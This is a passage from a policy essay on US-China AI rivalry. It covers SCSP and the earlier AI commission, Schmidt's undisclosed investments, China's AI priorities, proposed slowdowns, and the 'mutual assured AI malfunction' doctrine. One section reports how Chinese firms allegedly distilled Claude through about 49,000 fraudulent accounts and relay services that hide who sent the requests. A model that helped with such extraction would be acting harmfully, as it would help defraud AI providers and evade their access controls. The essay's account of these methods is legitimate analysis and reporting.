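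The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, opens by placing the United States in "a race to achieve global dominance". It calls for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, less AI regulation by the states and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Pentagon. It also calls for spreading American chips, models and standards as widely as possible abroad. Sacks said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack".

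The commissioners had also wanted the Pentagon to buy faster, but deregulation was not one of their main requests, and they had put far more weight on federal research spending. On chips, Sacks thought it better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware than for China to have a reason to build its own. In May 2025 the administration withdrew a Biden rule that had extended chip limits to most of the world, but it kept the October 2022 controls on China, and the plan called for better enforcement of chip controls.

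Policymakers used the claim that America must win to justify both withholding technology from a rival and selling it more widely. A politician can make that claim without adopting any particular recommendation, so shared language is the weakest evidence of the commission's influence.

### Who else made the case

People were already talking about an AI race with China before the commission first met. *The New Yorker* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his organisation needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. People who made such claims could cite China's own 2017 AI plan.

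Company lobbying explains Trump's policy better than it explains the 2022 chip controls. In its advice on the Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for data centres, government purchases and looser copyright rules. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the finished plan read like a "wish list" for the big AI firms (quoted in the institute's *Trump's Big Beautiful L.L.M*). The chip controls cost American companies sales. Nvidia has called export controls "misguided", and the trade body that represents Amazon and Microsoft has opposed stronger ones, although commissioners from those two companies had signed the commission's report, which asked for tighter controls on chipmaking machines.

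OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the October 2022 rules. But it made the power of AI obvious to the public, and it probably helps to explain what came next. According to Transformer, key Biden officials then grew much more concerned about AGI and the possibility that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. That concern owed little to the commission's report, which hardly discussed AGI.

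The commission most likely did more to shape Washington's response to China than to persuade it that China was a rival. It gave Congress usable legal text and drew both parties into the same programme. Its effect is clearest in the defence acts, where few others were offering such detailed wording, and hardest to trace in general attitudes towards China.

### Schmidt's investments and the commission's secrecy

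On 24 October 2022 CNBC's Eamon Javers reported that Schmidt had helped write AI laws "without publicly disclosing investments in A.I. startups". Schmidt held these investments while he chaired the commission. In December Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wrote to the defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, about press reports that Schmidt had used his positions on defence advisory boards to further his own financial interests. Her office summarised her questions in *Senator Warren Questions DoD on Former Google CEO's Conflicts of Interest* (2022).

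Warren (2022) noted in the letter that the law on federal advisory committees covered the commission and made Austin responsible for having members' interests checked against the conflict-of-interest rules. The Pentagon treats committee members as special government employees, meaning outsiders who serve the government part-time. They may not take part "personally and substantially" in matters that affect their own finances. They normally report their finances to ethics officials in confidence, so a member can keep investments from the public without breaking the disclosure rules. Following those rules does not settle the more serious question of whether Schmidt should have stepped back from particular decisions.

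Responding to similar criticism a year earlier, Schmidt's spokesperson told WIRED that Schmidt was appointed for his expertise in technology and had filed the required ethics paperwork, which Pentagon lawyers had reviewed. That answers the charge that he hid his investments from the government, but outsiders still can't judge whether the lawyers were right. The commissioners' ethics forms that EPIC obtained through its lawsuit had the details blacked out.

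Meredith Whittaker, then at the AI Now Institute, objected more broadly that the commission wrote policy from which its members' companies stood to gain, and called it "extraordinarily conflicted". For instance, it recommended a Pentagon AI platform that would buy computing and storage from a pool of approved cloud companies, and four commissioners worked for cloud companies. Bajraktari replied that most of the 15 commissioners came from outside the technology industry, and that the group had consulted hundreds of companies and academics as well as foreign allies. The public could not follow the discussions, which weakens his reply.

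According to EPIC, the public could not attend any of the commission's full meetings or working groups during its first year. That changed only in June 2020, when the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled on open meetings in *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020). By then, the commissioners had already sent Congress their first set of recommendations, with the legislative text attached. EPIC (2021) announced a settlement in July 2021, which ended the case.

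## The project's reports since 2022 and the dispute over what the race is

SCSP's leaders first warned that the United States could lose a contest over a range of technologies by 2030. By late 2026 they focused mainly on whose AI the world would use. This brought them closer to critics who say Beijing cares more about deploying AI than about reaching AGI first, although the leaders and these critics still want different policies.

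### A contest decided by 2030

SCSP's first full report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), drew on consultations with more than 225 experts. It said that by the end of the decade "we will know" whether free expression or censorship would shape the world, and that the technology competition with China would affect the answer. Schmidt and Bajraktari wrote in the preface that "there will be winners and losers."

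The report describes an imagined future in which the United States has lost. In it, China controls the supply chains for new energy technology, and Chinese companies replace American ones in cloud computing and internet search. Countries that depend on Chinese networks, including some US allies, will not oppose Beijing in a crisis, and China annexes Taiwan.

This makes clear what SCSP feared, but it groups together outcomes that could easily happen separately. For example, China could dominate solar power without taking Taiwan, and a country can buy Chinese equipment without copying Chinese censorship. SCSP also wrote that without a competitor like China, many new technologies "could be seen as areas for collaboration or merely of commercial interest". In its view, then, these technologies are a security problem largely because of the rivalry.

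The 2022 report set an agenda and left most detailed plans for later. In *Offset-X* (2023), SCSP proposed a military strategy named after earlier American efforts to offset a rival's larger forces with better technology. Robert Work had led the most recent of those efforts at the Pentagon. SCSP wanted large numbers of networked systems, people and machines fighting as teams, and software that forces could update quickly.

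*Generative AI: The Future of Innovation Power* (September 2023) covered systems like ChatGPT, which produce text, images and code. "Innovation power" is Schmidt's term for a country's ability to invent, adopt and adapt new technologies. SCSP has also addressed a series of memos to the president, and in 2024 its staff took up AGI.

### From better models to wider use

SCSP made its fullest case for diffusion in *The Open Frontier* (October 2026). According to NewsUSA's *American AI Models Must Become the Global Default*, a sponsored summary, SCSP's staff argued that technological leadership matters only if governments, companies and developers choose American AI. Their main evidence was Huawei, the Chinese telecoms equipment maker. The United States led in wireless research, but Huawei connected much of the world because it offered lower prices, better financing and faster construction. SCSP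 thinks China is repeating this with cheap AI models that anyone can download.

SCSP made three proposals:

- Give American developers of open models more computing power, capital and shared infrastructure.
- Pay for tools that show whether a model works for a given purpose, and publicise successful uses.
- Regulate models according to what they can do and how people use them, and not simply according to whether their weights are public.

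Adoption had been a concern before. The commission had wanted an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, and the 2022 report described the contest as one for "leadership and dominant market share". But the commission's largest request was for research money. SCSP now argues that a country can do good research and still lose, probably in response to how quickly Chinese companies match American models. A lead of a few months matters little unless customers adopt the better product and keep using it.

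The comparison with Huawei is weakest on whether users would stay with Chinese models, because a phone network is expensive to replace, while a company can often swap one downloaded model for another. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) offers the best reply, which is that Chinese companies can give the weights away, sell the services around them and profit from the resulting dependence. If so, the contest is mostly about cloud services, chips and technical support, and better American open models would be only part of an answer.

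### Copying American models

Also in October 2026, SCSP published a report on distillation. The web version, *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, relies heavily on figures from Anthropic. Anthropic accused four Chinese firms of extracting at least 44.8 million exchanges from its model Claude through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 28.8 million of these exchanges to operators linked to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within a day.

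SCSP describes a chain that begins with "transfer stations", services that relay requests to an American company while hiding who sent them. A Chinese developer can collect the answers and train a model on them. If the developer then releases the weights, anyone, including the Chinese state, can reuse the model. SCSP found documented state use or research for DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models, but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot.

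SCSP acknowledges that the numbers are one company's allegations and that using a transfer station does not prove a customer is distilling anything. It also accepts that Chinese engineers have made real advances and that benchmark scores cannot separate those from the gains due to distillation. DeepSeek's R1 narrowed the gap more sharply in January 2025 than any other model SCSP charts, yet DeepSeek has by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's count. The counts cover different periods, so its low count doesn't clear DeepSeek, but it makes it hard to treat the volume of copying as a measure of how much copying helped.

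The report also gives a reason to doubt the commission's earlier claim about first-mover advantage. If competitors can learn from a leading model by asking it questions, some of the leader's spending helps them catch up.

### How SCSP reaches its audience

Besides publishing reports, SCSP runs an AI expo and summits on AI in health, robotics and quantum science, and Bajraktari co-hosts live briefings in Washington twice a week. SCSP's commission on robotics issued ten preliminary findings in October 2026, and another commission works on quantum technology. In September, SCSP and the polling company Gallup published a survey of American attitudes to AI.

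SCSP also pays to reach people who don't attend Washington summits. On 3 November 2026 the Timberjay, a local newspaper in northern Minnesota, published the sponsored summary of *The Open Frontier* on its website. The page was labeled "sponsored content", but the article described SCSP as non-partisan and presented no opposing view.

### What China wants from AI

China's aim of leading the world in AI by 2030 is "a fixture of practically every Congressional briefing", according to Lin (2026) in *Forged in a Knife Fight*. Critics of the race framing say that what Beijing has done since setting that goal is better evidence of its priorities. China's main national AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on spreading the use of AI across the economy and does not mention AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer pointed out. The five-year plan of March 2026 refers only to exploring "development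 paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would require.

Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals five years ahead. Kyle Chan argues in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are competing to make AI efficient, get it widely used and build it into physical machines. He made the same argument in written testimony to the House committee on China.

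The spending figures are consistent with this. Brookings noted that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chinese firms might spend far more if they could buy the best chips, so the figures are weak evidence of what they want. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they hope to build AGI. The critics' argument is therefore more convincing about the Chinese state than about the companies.

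Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race talk in 2018, now calls the race towards decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling. If American leaders say that the first country to reach AGI will dominate the rest, and restrict China's access to chips for that reason, Chinese leaders have grounds to start the crash programme that the Americans feared. Race talk could also weaken people in China who favour caution, as one person's account illustrates. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant said the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, about a race for "global dominance", had made it very hard to argue for safety guardrails.

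SCSP's best answer came in its newsletter, from Channing Lee, its director for global partnerships. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, Lee (2026) agreed with much of the critics' description. She wrote that Americans argue about safety and speed, while the main argument in China is between speed and control, meaning the Communist Party's control over information and social order. Her chief evidence was an essay published that month by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He proposed stronger Party leadership, closer monitoring and more domestic technology, but did not propose slowing down.

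Lee also described how the security ministry and the internet regulator press for control, while the economic planning and industry ministries press for speed. The AI+ Initiative aims for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Some researchers in China worry about losing control of advanced AI, but they appear to have far less power than either group of agencies. Public military doctrine shows little support for restraint.

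If Lee is right, China's reluctance to slow down has strong domestic causes and would probably persist even if American rhetoric changed. Other evidence supports this view. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained tied to geopolitical competition. The newsletter AI Safety in China described a report from a major state-affiliated think tank that acknowledged the risk of losing control of AGI but ranked it a medium-to-low priority. None of this refutes Ó hÉigeartaigh, because American pressure can increase a reluctance that already exists.

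Although their language suggests otherwise, the two sides now agree that Beijing puts great weight on AI adoption and that China has a real but weak movement concerned with the risks of frontier AI. They disagree about whether a strategy of using AI widely across the economy threatens the United States. The journal *American Affairs* takes a position between them, treating China's wish for leadership as beyond dispute but warning Americans not to dismiss its focus on applications as settling for less. CNAS's *Sharper* (2026) also describes two countries seeking global leadership through "dramatically different strategies".

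SCSP has largely conceded the factual point about AGI by adopting diffusion as the test, but it still describes the competition as a race. A contest over adoption lacks even the vague finish line of a race to AGI, and many countries will use both American and Chinese models. This makes it harder to argue that the contest must have a single winner, or to say when the emergency would be over.

### The 2021 forecast in late 2026

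The commissioners gave China "a reasonable chance" of becoming the leading centre of AI innovation within a decade. Just over half of that decade has passed, and different countries lead on different measures.

American companies still have the most capable models. At a Harvard forum on 5 October 2026, Jake Sullivan put their lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). He credited the lead largely to chips. China makes about 4% as many as Nvidia, he said, although smuggling and remote access raise its effective share to nearly 40%. Bajraktari agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck".

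The gap between American and Chinese models narrowed a great deal after 2023, but it is less certain that it is closing steadily, because it has both grown and shrunk since early 2025. According to The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, the research group Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Sullivan's six months is close to that average. SCSP's chart of Epoch's index, which combines more than 50 benchmarks, shows the gap falling from about 26 points in September 2023 to three in January 2025, then growing to nine by November 2025. In a later comparison, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 163 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 158.

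China leads in open-weight models. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, found that a Chinese laboratory had the largest and most capable open model in almost every month of 2026, according to Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 in July. That month, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* argued against the growing alarm about "losing the AI race".

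Two things could limit this lead. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes open weights as partly a way of coping with a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders think leaves the country about two years behind. It also reports that Beijing is moving towards security reviews for frontier models and may keep the most sensitive ones in China. The best Chinese models might then stop being open, which would weaken the strategy that SCSP fears.

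Adoption is the hardest to judge. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US commission on China, Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models that developers had derived from Qwen, the largest such family on Hugging Face. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports over 700 million downloads of Qwen and over 100 million daily users of ByteDance's Doubao chatbot. Price is a large part of the appeal. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported that businesses can use cheap models for routine work and save expensive ones for their hardest problems.

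Downloads indicate developers' interest but don't measure how much useful work the models do. Jeffrey Ding, who studies how technologies spread, argues that China has a "diffusion deficit". In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he points out that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate, despite having strong domestic suppliers. China may therefore be better at distributing models than at getting its own companies to use them well.

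The commissioners were right that China could come close to the frontier quickly, but their warning about it taking the lead has not yet come true. Their idea that an early lead would reinforce itself looks doubtful for models, which competitors have matched within months. It looks stronger for chips, which Sullivan sees as the main source of America's advantage.

### Calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. The signatories noted that companies and countries were all under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

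On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown in AI development so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis quickly agreed that a slower pace was necessary (Isaac 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini 2026) described Presidents Trump and Xi as seeming uninterested. Trump denounced efforts to constrain AI as a "sick conspiracy" that would help only China, and China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's idea as "fearmongering".

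Trump and Xi met in Washington later that month. The White House announced a channel for communicating about incidents and a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, which was to meet by November. Lee stressed in SCSP's newsletter that neither side had agreed to slow anything down. Both governments had rejected restraint while agreeing to manage risks together, but she thought this only seemed paradoxical, because each had its own idea of what the risks were. She asked whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

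The two governments agreed to talk even though Trump still said he intended to outpace China. This is some evidence against the claim that describing AI as a race blocks cooperation, but it is weak because a dialogue commits neither government to doing anything.

At Harvard, Bajraktari emphasized competition. He accused China of taking technologies such as 5G, drones and solar panels, producing them at scale and selling them cheaply worldwide, and he wanted the United States to be more "aggressive" in building a common technology stack with its allies. Sullivan, who had told SCSP in 2022 that the United States needed the largest possible lead in chips, now said that "perhaps the most important race" was avoiding a race to the bottom on safety. He doubted that China was ready for an agreement on the pace of frontier AI development but expected diplomacy to become unavoidable.

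Schmidt's statements have varied. A talk he gave at an SCSP expo spread widely on Chinese social media in June 2026. In it, he said that he and others had tried hard to keep AI chips out of China and that the policy was beginning to fail. He also disliked China's promotion of open-source AI because it was largely outside American control. IT之家, a Chinese technology site, covered the talk in *谷歌前CEO施密特批中国AI开源* (2026).

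On 22 October, at a conference in San Francisco, Schmidt predicted that most countries would use Chinese models, but said that the competition was not zero-sum, that China was not America's enemy and that the two should talk and cooperate. The source is *谷歌前CEO：中美AI差距仅6个月* (2026), a short item in the state-run China Daily (中国日报), which had an obvious reason to highlight those remarks. If the summary is accurate, Schmidt expects an outcome that *The Open Frontier* would count as losing, but he no longer describes it as a victory for an enemy.

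Even if the critics are right that Beijing has no special interest in AGI, Chinese companies only about six months behind could take the lead during a long American pause. A slowdown that included China would avoid this, but someone would have to persuade Beijing to join and then check that it complied. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thought that competing incentives within the industry could also make a slowdown unlikely.

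### The case against a crash programme

Schmidt had already argued that it would be too dangerous for the United States to race to AGI through a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. He made this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), written with Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Alexandr Wang, then head of the AI company Scale AI. A congressional commission on China had recommended such a programme four months earlier. Wang was a surprising co-author, since in January he had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

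Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argued that a country that built superintelligence first might dominate all the others, or might lose control of the system and endanger everyone. They thought China could accept neither outcome, so it would try to stop an American project, first with spying and cyberattacks and perhaps eventually by attacking data centres, which are hard to hide or defend. The United States would do the same to a Chinese project. The three called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and wanted governments to make it more stable.

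They still wanted the United States to compete, especially by making more of its own chips and using AI in its armed forces. They also wanted to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. Their position fits SCSP's later emphasis on adoption fairly well, since a country can compete for customers without trying to monopolize superintelligence. Amodei later sought restraint through independent audits and global cooperation, whereas they relied mainly on each side's fear of sabotage.

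That fear restrains a government only if its rival can tell how close that government is to superintelligence and can reliably stop it, and both are doubtful. AI has improved through many steps, none of them an obvious moment to attack, and destroying a data centre achieves little if copies of the model exist elsewhere. Governments could also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026 might reduce that danger if each side believed what the other said.
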